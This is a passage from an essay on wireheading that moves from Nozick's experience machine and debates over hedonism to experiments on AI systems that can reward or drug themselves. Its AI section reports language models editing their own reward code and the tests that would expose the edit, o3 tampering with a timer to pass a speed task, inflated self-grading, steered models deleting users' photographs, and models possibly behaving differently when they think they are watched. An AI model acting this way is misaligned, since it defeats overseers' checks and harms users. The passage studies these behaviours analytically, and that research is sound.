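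Some direct evidence suggests that familiarity matters. In Weijers's first American survey, each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, cut the odds of refusing by more than a third. People who had felt depressed in the past week were also more likely to accept. But Weijers tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the link with virtual reality disappeared in his second survey, so it is a poor basis for predicting what people would choose in the twenty-second century.

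### Accepting out of conviction

Most of these people gave a quick reaction. Argument could also change some refusers' minds, if careful thought led them to conclude that pleasure is all that matters and that their reluctance was a mistake.

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, took this possibility seriously in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Drawing on Olds and Milner's experiments, he imagined future people with electrodes in their skulls that produce the pleasures of food, drink and sex. They would work a few hours a week and spend the rest of their time stimulating themselves. A utilitarian can usually object that such pleasures lead to nothing further, whereas poetry or mathematics sharpens the mind and may benefit others. Smart saw that this objection is much weaker once automatic factories supply everyone's needs.

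Smart still recoiled from the idea, and he tried to explain why without giving up utilitarianism. The electrode operator is certainly contented, but Smart thought that when we call someone happy, we also express a favourable attitude to that kind of life. Since most of us dislike the prospect of living as the operator does, we hesitate to call the operator happy.

This explains the hesitation rather well, but it can't support a lasting refusal, because it makes whether the operators count as happy depend on the attitudes of whoever is judging. A generation that grew up among electrode operators might like the prospect, and would then call the operators happy without making a logical mistake.

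A bolder hedonist would say that our recoil from the machine is itself a mistake. In ordinary life, real friends and achievements are the most dependable sources of pleasure, while false ones tend to disappoint. We therefore learn to want the real thing, and we keep wanting it even in the one imaginary case where it makes no difference to how we feel. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein made an argument of this kind in 2000, holding that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem unrelated to it.

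The weakness of Silverstein's argument is that a desire's origin doesn't settle what the desire is for. A woman may have come to love her children partly because they made her happy, and now want them to do well after her death, when she will feel nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most people offered the machine choose the less pleasant option, which counts against the view that they are secretly after pleasure. It does accept a weaker version of that view, that some people may refuse because the thought of connecting is unpleasant now, much as others put off going to the dentist.

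The reply from bias also gives no reason to believe hedonism. If it succeeds completely, people's reluctance is no evidence about what is valuable, but that only removes an objection to the theory. Weijers himself concluded that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence either way. Someone who permanently accepts the implant because of hedonism needs the theory to be true, or at least probable.

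Even a convinced hedonist might decline the machine, because hedonism about welfare doesn't require people to pursue only their own good. Someone who cares about everyone's pleasure still has a reason to stay out of it while others need help, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that those others may include future generations.

### Achievement, knowledge and other people

Critics of hedonism have looked for cases in which pleasure is equal and only reality differs. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loved him and his colleagues respected him. In one version he was right, and in the other everyone was deceiving him for personal gain. He felt the same in both, yet the second life seems much worse. The Templeton Foundation draws the same lesson from Nozick's machine, in which your achievements, spouse and children would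 all be fake.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that such comparisons bring in morality. A real novelist or scientist does some good in the world, while one in a machine does none, so we prefer the real life for reasons unrelated to the person's own welfare. This reply works less well for the businessman, who seems to have lost something himself even though his business might do as much good in either version.

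But these cases show only that people prefer reality when they don't have to give up any pleasure for it. Even someone 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true would choose the true friends, because the pleasure is the same either way and hedonism might be wrong. In a survey by Richard Rowland, more than 90 per cent of people preferred the real life for a stranger when the two lives were equally pleasant, but they had no option to answer that the lives were equally good. Refusing the implant would mean giving up lifelong bliss, and people's preference for reality might then be much weaker.

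Many philosophers who reject hedonism hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, this respects the idea that what is good for someone must be connected with what they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. The doctor wants to cure patients, and neither the machine nor the implant would satisfy that desire. But the theory also implies that people who truly want the machine are better off in it, so it gives people little reason to refuse unless they already want to.

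One refinement is to ask what a fully informed version of a person would want for that person. But this version might have to try the implant to be fully informed about it, and if trying it created a craving, their judgment would no longer be impartial.

Yudkowsky defended refusal in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). He recalled a talk by the futurist Gregory Stock, who predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much better than the real thing that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them. He likes the joy of discovery, but he wants an actual discovery too, and he sees no reason why everything he values should reduce to happiness.

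Yudkowsky agreed with Stock's prediction about what people would enjoy but disagreed about what to do. A hedonist can call this attitude irrational only by assuming that enjoyment is the one thing worth wanting, which is what the two sides disagree about. So there is no obvious way to persuade someone like Yudkowsky by argument alone. He would also have trouble persuading a sincere hedonist, who would hear the same story and wonder why anyone would turn down the pill.

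Philosophers have heard these arguments most often, and they still refuse by about six to one. This suggests that argument rarely converts people to the machine, but it isn't a clean test, because textbooks have presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism for decades. Weijers found 28 scholars who had written that the refutation succeeds. Guido Löhr's 2018 experiments suggest that training helps only a little. Philosophers answered different versions of the question only slightly more consistently than other people did, and 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the story, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople. PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* also reports that the survey's editors had second thoughts about asking whether philosophers would enter, and considered asking instead what it would be rational to do.

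### Raising the baseline

People who refuse the machine may be most likely to change their minds if they are offered something that leaves the rest of their lives in place. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, has argued for such an alternative since the 1990s. In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, first published in 1999, he proposed that genetic engineering could replace pain and misery with lifelong "gradients" of well-being. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

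Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, revises the case using newer biology. Each person's mood tends to return to a typical level, the hedonic set-point, after good and bad events. Pearce cites twin studies that attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in long-term well-being to genes. He wants to raise the set-point, which he distinguishes sharply from sending current into a reward pathway. He thinks the rat at the lever is driven by wanting, whereas his proposal would act on the separate systems that produce liking.

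A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let a person's mood at any moment be

*b* + *e*

where *b* is the set-point and *e* is the effect of whatever has just happened. Suppose that *b* is now 0 for the doctor, that curing a patient adds 3 and that losing one subtracts 4. With the implant, her mood is 100 whatever happens to her patients. Under Pearce's proposal *b* might rise to 10, so that she feels 13 after a cure and 6 after a death. The gap is still 7, so medicine rewards her just as much as before. Since she would go on curing people, the argument from present aims gives her no reason to decline, and it might favour accepting if cheerful doctors work better.

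This is still hedonic wireheading by the definition used here, but Pearce rejects the label. He argues that an AI system that games its reward signal exploits a gap between the signal and what its designers wanted, whereas human pleasure has no designer behind it. He is right that happier people would not be cheating evolution, which had no plan for human flourishing. But people have plans of their own, and a change in their pleasures could lead them to abandon those plans. Pearce admits this. He agrees that increasing liking while abolishing wanting would leave people passively content, and that this would be wireheading in the bad sense.

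His main evidence that the combination can work is that some people are already unusually cheerful and lead full, active lives. He also points to patients who returned to their work and friendships after deep brain stimulation relieved their severe depression. These cases show that a better mood is compatible with an active life within the range people now experience, but they don't show what would happen far above that range. In the model, the doctor would feel better after a patient's death than she now feels after a cure, and some people would think something had gone wrong with her even if she worked as hard as ever.

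The gradients might also be hard to keep. If the brain could not register any mood above 12, a set-point of 10 would cut the reward for a cure from 3 to 2, and a set-point of 12 would remove it entirely. Each increase in the set-point would be pleasant, so she might be slow to notice that her patients' recoveries no longer cheered her up.

### Wireheads who go to work

Andrés Gómez Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, accepts the word "wireheading", which Pearce avoids. In *Wireheading Done Right* he tries to design permanent happiness that leaves people able to earn a living, so that more ruthless competitors don't crowd them out. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement of exercise, stimulants or looking forward to something. Slow euphoria is the comfort of a hug or an opioid. Spiritual euphoria comes from a changed view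 of life as a whole, for example through meditation or psychedelic drugs.

He thinks anyone who pursued only one of these would get stuck. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person happens to be doing, so people on methamphetamine may repeat one task for tens of hours. It also fixes their attention on the present, and they stop planning for a future self who no longer seems to be them. Too much slow euphoria makes people unproductive, and spiritual euphoria can leave them with strange beliefs.

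His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens the response to itself and makes another kind easier to reach, which reinforces moving between pleasures. Two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, wake up full of energy and work hard, spend the afternoon in creative and visionary states, and relax blissfully at night. They never feel bad or want to stay in one state for long.

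This addresses the problem of the lever, since a rat wired like Leona would lose interest in pressing after a while and do something else. But nobody has built anything like it. Gómez Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars, and he says that safeguards against fast euphoria don't yet exist. His requirements may also conflict. He wants wireheads to see the world accurately and to be able to leave any state of mind that traps them, but also never to feel worse than neutral. A person who can't feel bad about anything may find it harder to notice that something is wrong, and Leona wouldn't learn from the rotation alone that her work had become useless.

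Link and Leona are happy all the time because someone altered the machinery of their pleasure, so they count as having accepted wireheading if the standard is permanent use. Yet they work, keep their friends and go on learning, unlike the person at the switch. We would learn very little about whether their civilisation was in trouble by counting them as wireheads. It matters more whether their pleasure still depends on what happens around them, and whether they could give it up if they came to think they should.

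Many people who would refuse the implant might accept a higher set-point or a brain like Leona's, and could do so without betraying anything they value. They could then drift towards the implant by the kind of small steps that Turchin and Denkenberger describe. Yudkowsky's rule of never taking the pill works because he knows which pill he means. The doctor whose set-point has already gone up twice would have to decide which increase to refuse, and the first two would have changed the feelings that guide her decision.

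## What have AI systems done when they could reward themselves?

Researchers have already given AI systems control of their own scores and of internal patterns that work somewhat like moods, though nobody can yet offer a person the implant. According to the theorem about realistic agents, an agent refuses to tamper if it judges the future by its present aims and those aims concern the world. The theorem doesn't show whether training produces such agents, and only experiments on trained systems can settle that.

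### Does training on reward make a system want reward?

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable learner would probably tamper with its reward. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as its reward. While the camera's view of the box is clear, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. If its reward jumps to 1, the reward depends on what the camera reads. The agent then does best by keeping a 1 in front of the camera and using every resource it can get to stop anyone from taking it away.

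The argument assumes that the agent plans to get as much reward as it can, is good at forming hypotheses, gives up little by experimenting, and has no strong bias towards the theory its designers had in mind.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, rejected this last assumption in an essay of the same year, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. He pointed out that in most modern training, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the system. In the simplest method of this kind, called REINFORCE, the adjustment after an action *a* is

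change in parameters = α × (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability the system gave the action, and ∇ log π(*a*) is the direction of change that raises that probability fastest. *R* is the reward, *b* is the average of recent rewards, and α sets the step size. If the average is 0.6, the system becomes a little more likely to repeat an action that earns 0.9 and a little less likely to repeat one that earns 0.3. The formula doesn't require the system to know or care about *R*.

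Turner imagined a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will know that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it again. But it has no motive to strengthen that tendency, because training has only strengthened its interest in rubbish.

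The same formula shows how a system could come to seek reward. Training does not make a system more likely to tamper with its reward if it never does so during training, however much reward tampering would have brought. But if it tampers by accident and gets a reward of 1 when the average is 0.6, it becomes more likely to tamper again. Turner accepted that a system could come to value reward, and denied only that training on reward generally has that result. Whether it does therefore depends largely on what the system happens to try during training. It also depends on what the system knows, since a language model's training data, unlike the robot's, may include a good deal of text about how developers train language models.

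Later experiments provide evidence for both sides. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks at which it could cheat, starting with flattery and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the edit. A model not trained on the earlier tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. The trained model's rate, about one in 700, is low, but nobody had trained it to edit its reward. It had apparently learned something more general about getting high scores.

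*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports much higher rates of cheating. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of its time, cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When one task required it to make a program run faster, it interfered with the timer that measured the speed. These evaluation scores had no effect on o3's training, so whatever habit produced the cheating had outlasted the rewards that presumably created it. o3 didn't behave like Turner's robot, though it's hard to say whether it wanted a high score or had simply learned that finishing a task means passing its test.

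Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's It Going?*, studied how reward training affects a language model's internal activity by comparing runs that earned reward with runs that earned punishment. The task was emotionally neutral, but the difference in activity resembled the model's representations of good and bad emotions. This difference also tracked whether the model was achieving its goal, and artificially adding it changed how readily the model backtracked. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, note that this pattern seems to exist before reinforcement learning, which then makes use of it.

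A pattern that tracks success can guide a system's behaviour without being its goal, just as a driver can use a fuel gauge without caring where the needle points. But such a pattern is the closest known thing in a language model to the mechanism the implant would stimulate.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested the simplest form of self-reward. They used the REINFORCE method above to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds each on classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news stories in one sentence. In one version, the model graded its own answers and the grade became its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an external check. A third version used the external check without self-grading.

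Their theory predicts what should happen. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most *r* on average. A model that always awards itself 1 gets at least

1 − *r*

more at each step than a model that works honestly, and this holds however much either discounts the future. A model that can answer perfectly has nothing to gain from inflating its grade, and one that does badly has almost the whole range to gain.

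On the summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. The average self-assigned grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence. Some of that overconfidence may not be a mistake, because the accuracy score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few.

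The models inflated their own grades less on tasks with clear right answers, such as film reviews, where the inflation was about 0.20. Mistral, unlike Llama, still got about three-quarters of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a system can take unearned reward while still doing its task.

These results are better evidence about training than about choice. The models sometimes gave high grades, and the training program strengthened whatever had produced them. The models didn't consider the option of rewarding themselves and choose it. A model with a firm aim of grading honestly might have continued to do so for a while, but each honest grade below the recent average would have made honest grading a little less likely. An agent's present aims protect it from that pressure only if it can stop training from changing them.

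### An agent that could reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* reports a stranger result, in which agents lost their task even though wireheading was not worth its cost to them. The agents were small networks in a grid world. They had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which earned them up to 1. They also had three simulated needs: to see new places, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need *h* started at 0.5 and slowly grew. The agent's total discomfort was

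*D* = *h*₁² + *h*₂² + *h*₃²

and any fall in *D* counted as reward. One further action, which the experimenter could switch on or off, set all three needs to zero at once.

The total reward from relief in an episode is the discomfort at the start minus the discomfort at the end, so it can never exceed the starting value of 0.75, however often the agent presses the reset button. The best strategy was therefore to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal, which could earn at least 1.46 on every layout checked.

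Without the button, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, but with it only 2 did. In a second task, all 20 agents learned without the button and none of 20 learned with it. Agents with the button collected nearly all the available relief but earned less than half of what they could have. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about 15 per cent of episodes.

The agents' behaviour as a whole stayed close to random, and they mostly didn't press the button over and over as Olds's rats did. An agent choosing among the seven actions at random would press it about 14 per cent of the time. These agents pressed it 6 to 10 per cent of the time when needs grew slowly, and 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster. The author, Chase Metoyer, concludes that they failed to learn the task, and warns against saying that they learned to tamper.

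A likely reason is that the needs had been guiding them. With the relief signal and no button, all 20 agents in one setting learned the task, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the reward for reaching the goal. An agent whose needs are already at zero gets no relief from picking up a key. That would explain why the signal stopped helping, but not why only 1 agent in 20 succeeded with both the signal and the button, fewer than with no signal.

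Metoyer then charged the agents for each press:

| Cost of each press | Agents that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No button | 20 of 20 |

The experimenter had predicted that agents would keep pressing the button and fail when pressing carried a penalty of 0.1. All 20 agents succeeded, although 7 still pressed it at least once per episode. A modest penalty was enough here, but the experimenter imposed it, so the agents that left the button alone are not examples of refusal without enforced norms.

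The experiment also shows that wireheading could do harm without being irresistible. If discomfort pushes a learner to try harder things, an easy way to relieve that discomfort may keep the learner from ever discovering what those things offer.

### Images that models prefer to a cure for cancer

Other experiments concern states in language models that function like pleasure. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, define "functional wellbeing" as the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad. They measured it by asking models to choose between experiences, asking them how they felt, and observing when they ended conversations. Across 56 models, these measures agreed more closely as the models got larger.

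The team also made what they call euphorics, inputs designed to be as attractive to a model as possible. To make an image, they started from random noise, had the model compare it with other things, and adjusted every pixel to make the model prefer it more. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, reports that the model preferred the image to the best natural picture after about 75 of the 500 steps. The results still look like coloured static to people. The models described them as showing kittens, pandas, a smiling woman with a baby, and Buddhas in gardens, and preferred them to news that someone had cured cancer.

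The repeated-choice test comes closest to the rat's lever. A model had four unlabelled options, which led to euphoric images, pleasant natural images, unpleasant natural images, and images designed to be as bad as possible. Over 100 rounds, the model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. According to the guide, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose the euphoric option 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent and Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent. Random choice would have given 25 per cent. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, its adjustable values.

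The Center for AI Safety's summary of *AI Wellbeing* describes this as addiction-like, drug-seeking behaviour, but the test does not support a claim that strong. The models had to pick something every round, and they could choose the euphoric images without neglecting a task or enduring a punishment. Choosing the best of four desserts a hundred times does not make a person an addict. The result is also somewhat circular, because the researchers built the images to win comparisons of this kind. However, the test also shows that the models learned from experience which unlabelled option led to the images, and kept choosing it.

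A willingness to give something up would be better evidence of craving. The researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Compliance rose, but usually by less than 5 percentage points and rarely by more than 10. In contrived text comparisons, models chose a euphoric passage about sunlight, fresh bread and loved ones over saving a human life. That choice is disturbing but hypothetical, and the results from the unsafe requests are a better guide to what a model would do.

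Euphorics may also do less damage than expected. Models that saw them did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, while the share of their experiences that counted as positive rose from 79 to 96 per cent. This is closer to Pearce's proposal to raise the set-point than to the rat in the box. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds a condition Pearce would recognise, that an intervention that improves a model's welfare must leave it able to register whether it is succeeding or failing. Standard tests don't check this. A model could answer exam questions well and still be slower to notice that a long project had gone wrong.

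An image reaches a model through its ordinary inputs, so in Gao's terminology the euphorics deceive the mechanism rather than tamper with it. The model seems to respond to a garden that isn't there. In that respect, the euphorics are more like Nozick's experience machine than the implant.

### Forty drugs for a language model

A steering vector is closer to the implant. It is a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to push the model towards a given state or style. To make one for calm, for example, they record the model's activity on stories with a calm narrator and subtract its activity on neutral stories.

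In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Black and Bloom (2026) gave two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, a library of 40 such vectors to use on themselves. They did most of the work in two or three days at a UK AI Security Institute hackathon, and they warn that it is rough. The library included emotions such as "blissful" and "melancholic", mental styles such as "focused" and "creative", and imitations of real and fictional drugs, from caffeine to soma. A model could take any of them and set the dose, and another tool cleared the effects.

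When the models had nothing else to do, both chose "creative", "focused" and "curious" about twice as often as anything else. These states are more like the effects of a mild stimulant than those of a euphoric drug. Oddly, unpleasant states made up about three times as large a share of the smaller model's choices when the vectors worked as when Black and Bloom secretly replaced them with a placebo. The larger model showed no such difference. Both models would act drunk or drugged on the placebo, so a model's claim to be intoxicated is poor evidence that anything has happened to it.

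In early trials the models often took such large doses that they could no longer use the tool for clearing the effects, and they got stuck in repetitive and sometimes distressing loops. Black and Bloom added a monitor, which they call a "trip sitter", to clear the effects the first time a model's writing broke down and end the session the second time. The models needed this outside help because they had lost the ability to return, whereas users in the argument for eventual wireheading no longer want to return.

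In about 1,000 runs on ordinary mathematics problems where the instructions did not require the vectors, the models never used them. When Black and Bloom did require them, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while the larger model's hardly changed. Zero uses in 1,000 runs is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system that worked through another 1,000 problems would have about a 95 per cent chance of using a vector at least once.

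The models behaved differently under frustration. A simulated user rejected every answer for five rounds, whether or not it was right, and some of the problems had no solution. Qwen3-8B gave itself a vector in around 10 per cent of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive, and in up to 68 per cent when the user was sarcastic. Qwen3-32B stayed below 10 per cent whatever the user's tone.

Even then, the smaller model didn't mainly seek pleasure. It chose "focused" most often, as one might expect after repeated mistakes. Its second choice was "dumbed down", which it had almost never chosen when it had nothing else to do. Black and Bloom wonder whether this is a way to stop thinking under pressure. It could also be a bleak form of agreement with the user. The transcripts don't settle this, because the model rarely gave a reason before taking anything.

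### Leaving a bad state without seeking a good one

Berg and Kaiser asked a similar question without telling the model, OLMo-2-32B, what it was being given. They built a single vector for pleasant versus unpleasant states from short passages about feelings such as contentment, relief, dread and frustration. Each session began with two normal turns. They then applied an "adjustment" and had the model write with it active, so that it could see the effect on its own text. After removing the adjustment, they gave the model eight rounds in which it could use one tool to reapply it and another to remove it.

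After exposure to the full positive state, the model applied it to itself at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of 200 conversations. It also used the tool in 10 per cent of conversations where it had experienced no adjustment, so most of the use looks like curiosity or habit. Berg and Kaiser found no significant difference between the two rates (p = 0.35). With samples of this size, the true rate after exposure could be anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower to about 10 points higher than the rate without it, so the test rules out a strong appetite for the state but not a mild one.

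From the second round on, the adjustment came back unless the model overrode it. The model removed negative adjustments on about 35 per cent of turns at full strength and 21 per cent at half strength. It removed patterns in random directions on only about 7 per cent of turns, so it wasn't just rejecting interference. It rarely sought out positive states, but it removed them on only 4 to 5 per cent of turns. This is a little like the students who wouldn't have entered Nozick's machine but would have stayed in it.

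Another experiment in the same study shows that such states can guide choices. A model wrote about two imaginary zones with meaningless names, and the researchers steered it towards a pleasant or unpleasant state during its visits to one of them. After switching the steering off, they asked where it wanted to continue. It tended to choose the zone with the more pleasant associations. This clearly held in five of seven models even when the text was identical in every condition and only the stored traces of the model's earlier processing differed.

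Berg and Kaiser also traced when this tendency appears in training, which bears on the dispute between Cohen's team and Turner. It was nearly absent in OLMo before chat training and still small after the model had learned to imitate good answers. Most of it appeared in a later stage that trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, with no ongoing reward to pursue. The last stage, reinforcement learning, slightly reduced it. So a model can learn to favour pleasant states without ever pursuing a reward signal, probably because training links positive representations with the outputs it encourages.

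But the model may not have been favouring its own pleasure. Steering passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits. The model also predicted that someone who had never seen either zone would share its preference. It seems to have treated the steered state as a feature of the zone that would matter to anyone choosing. An agent that wants to be in good places is much less likely to wirehead than one that wants to feel good.

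### Why the results differ

| What the model could do | Model | Free to do nothing? | How often it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose euphoric images | Three Qwen vision models | No | 61–82% of rounds (25% by chance) |
| Take a vector during ordinary maths | Qwen3-8B and 32B | Yes | 0 in about 1,000 runs |
| Take a vector when a user rejects every answer | Qwen3-8B | Yes | Up to 68% of runs |
| The same | Qwen3-32B | Yes | Under 10% of runs |
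| Apply a positive state | OLMo-2-32B | Yes | 13.5% of conversations (10% with no earlier steering) |
| Remove a negative state | OLMo-2-32B | Yes | About 35% of turns (7% for random patterns) |

The highest rates of seeking something pleasant come from the one test that required models to make a choice. A model shown four images had to pick one, whereas using a tool is an extra step that most models don't take without a reason. If the Qwen vision models could have skipped the images and done some work instead, their rates might have been far lower.

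The stimuli also differed in strength. The researchers spent hundreds of steps fitting each euphoric image to one model, and the images have little or no effect on other models. The steering vectors came from stories about human moods and were not optimised to be attractive, so OLMo's indifference to them doesn't show that it would be indifferent to every internal state. A vector optimised like the images, by searching for whatever the model most prefers, would be a much harder test.

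Any percentage in the table could also change a lot under a different script. Black and Bloom's models could read the names of the drugs, so a choice of "creative" may only reflect creativity's good reputation. OLMo was told only that it had an undocumented adjustment. The smaller Qwen's rate was about seven times as high with a sarcastic user as with an aggressive one. Tagliabue and Dung, in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), found that a model's stated preferences often predicted costly choices in a virtual environment, but that its answers were inconsistent across prompts.

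In the steering studies, bad states repeatedly prompted more action than good ones. If that holds generally, miserable agents would be most at risk of wireheading, which fits the evidence from Vietnam veterans and from people who felt depressed when asked about Nozick's machine. But another experiment is a reason to be cautious about interpreting these actions as attempts at relief.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steered models with a pattern that represents pain and offered them buttons. In the title of an earlier version, they claimed that models act to relieve pain. In the newer version, they report that steered Qwen models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photographs, another model's weights or their own in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, even when pressing brought no relief. Without steering, the models did so in at most 5 per cent. When the steered 32B model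 could choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94 per cent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues now think that the pattern mostly disrupts the avoidance of harm. OLMo's removals are harder to explain this way, because removing the adjustment harmed nobody and the removal rate rose with the dose. Still, a steered model may use a tool because it is confused, not because it is seeking comfort.

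### Whether anyone feels it

None of this shows that the models feel pleasure or pain. Ren said the same to the magazine Fortune (Gioino, 2026, *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*). A model trained to sound grateful when thanked may just be good at sounding grateful. In the same article, the philosopher Jeff Sebo said the model might also be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

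Asking a model about its internal state doesn't reveal much. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected the pain pattern into three open models and asked whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named the pain in none of 2,880 trials. But a simple statistical classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal activity with at least 98 per cent accuracy, and the two smaller models could report the pain without error after a little training. The pattern also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain pattern, and in 16 to 29 per cent under sadness.

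Black and Bloom had slightly more success with a multiple-choice test, in which Qwen3-32B had to pick the vector it had just received from ten options. It scored about chance when they erased the traces of steering, and 14 percentage points higher when they left them in. So models have some access to these states, but it is patchy. OLMo sometimes wrote that as an AI it had no experiences, while removing the negative state in the same turn.

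*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) surveys the field and finds the evidence strongest for states that researchers induce by steering. We know less about the states that arise naturally while a model works, which are the ones that would give it a reason to seek relief.

Whether an AI feels these states is crucial to whether it would enjoy wireheading and to what people might owe it. It matters less for predicting the AI's behavior, since a state that a system keeps returning to could distract it from its work even if it felt nothing. The failure to report the states matters more for that prediction, because a model that can't tell whether it is in a state can hardly understand an offer of more of it. OLMo's lack of interest in the positive state may therefore have been due to ignorance rather than refusal.

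### From small models to strong ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, or much smaller networks. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which the companies with the strongest models don't give outsiders.

The findings about reward signals probably carry over best to more capable models. The advantage of 1 − *r* from grading oneself doesn't depend on model size, and training will reinforce inflated grades in a large model as readily as in a small one. Greater ability reduces the incentive to inflate grades, because a model that does its task nearly perfectly has little left to gain, but it also makes loopholes easier to find. *Satisfied, Not Solving* cites work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, sometimes with sudden jumps. The o3 example also suggests that models don't stop tampering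 simply because they become more capable.

Extrapolating the findings about pleasure is much riskier. Two models from the same family, released together, differed at least sevenfold in how often they drugged themselves under sarcasm. The larger one did so less often, but two models are too few to show that restraint grows with ability. If anything, the results in *AI Wellbeing* suggest the opposite. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and in every family tested the larger model was less happy than the smaller one. If misery drives self-medication, stronger models might have more reason to do it.

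Strong models may also detect when they are in an experiment. Africa and Ting worry that such a model could inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because the grades might influence whether people trust or deploy it. Such a model could also decline a drug it would otherwise take, to make a good impression, and might stop refusing once it believed nobody was watching.

These experiments also offered the models something far weaker than lasting wireheading. The effects wore off after a few turns or rounds, the tools were often unlabelled, and the models had no long-term project to lose. A closer test would interrupt a capable model halfway through days of work and offer it a well-documented way to put itself permanently in its most preferred state, making clear that the work would then stop. Researchers would have to repeat the offer many times, in many wordings, without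 letting the model know it was a test.

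## Would selection leave only those who refuse?

A population could end up mostly refusing even if most people would accept the offer at first, as long as those who accept leave fewer descendants. Pearce (2017) makes this objection to electrodes in his essay collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*. He argues that wireheading is not "evolutionarily stable", meaning that a few non-wireheads could spread through a population of wireheads. Wireheads "don't want to raise baby wireheads", he writes, so people who did want children would eventually outnumber them. The woman with the thalamic electrode fits this description, since she neglected her family while using it, but nobody knows how a perfect implant would affect birth rates.

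Tomasik gives a more general reason to expect the same result. Pleasure evolved because it leads animals to do things that help them survive and reproduce, and an animal that can get the pleasure without doing those things tends to neglect them. If a drug is common enough in a species' surroundings, he expects the species to evolve to find it less rewarding. He is unsure whether selection is the only reason wireheading is rare today.

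### From 1 per cent to 97 per cent

Suppose 1 per cent of a population would refuse the implant and everyone else accepts it. Children always take after their parents, and refusers leave 1.5 times as many successors per generation as accepters do. After *n* generations, the refusers' share of the population is

0.01 × 1.5ⁿ / (0.01 × 1.5ⁿ + 0.99)

The share who refuse is only about 7 per cent after 5 generations, but it reaches about 57 per cent after 12 and 97 per cent after 20. With 30 years to a generation, reaching 57 per cent would take 360 years and reaching 97 per cent 600 years.

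The 1.5 is invented, and a smaller advantage would mainly slow the process. If refusers left only 1.05 times as many successors, they would need about 95 generations, or nearly 3,000 years, to become the majority. The advantage could also be much larger. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) mentions the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average. If refusers had nine children for every two that accepters had, and all the children kept their parents' views, refusers would go from 1 to 81 per cent in four generations.

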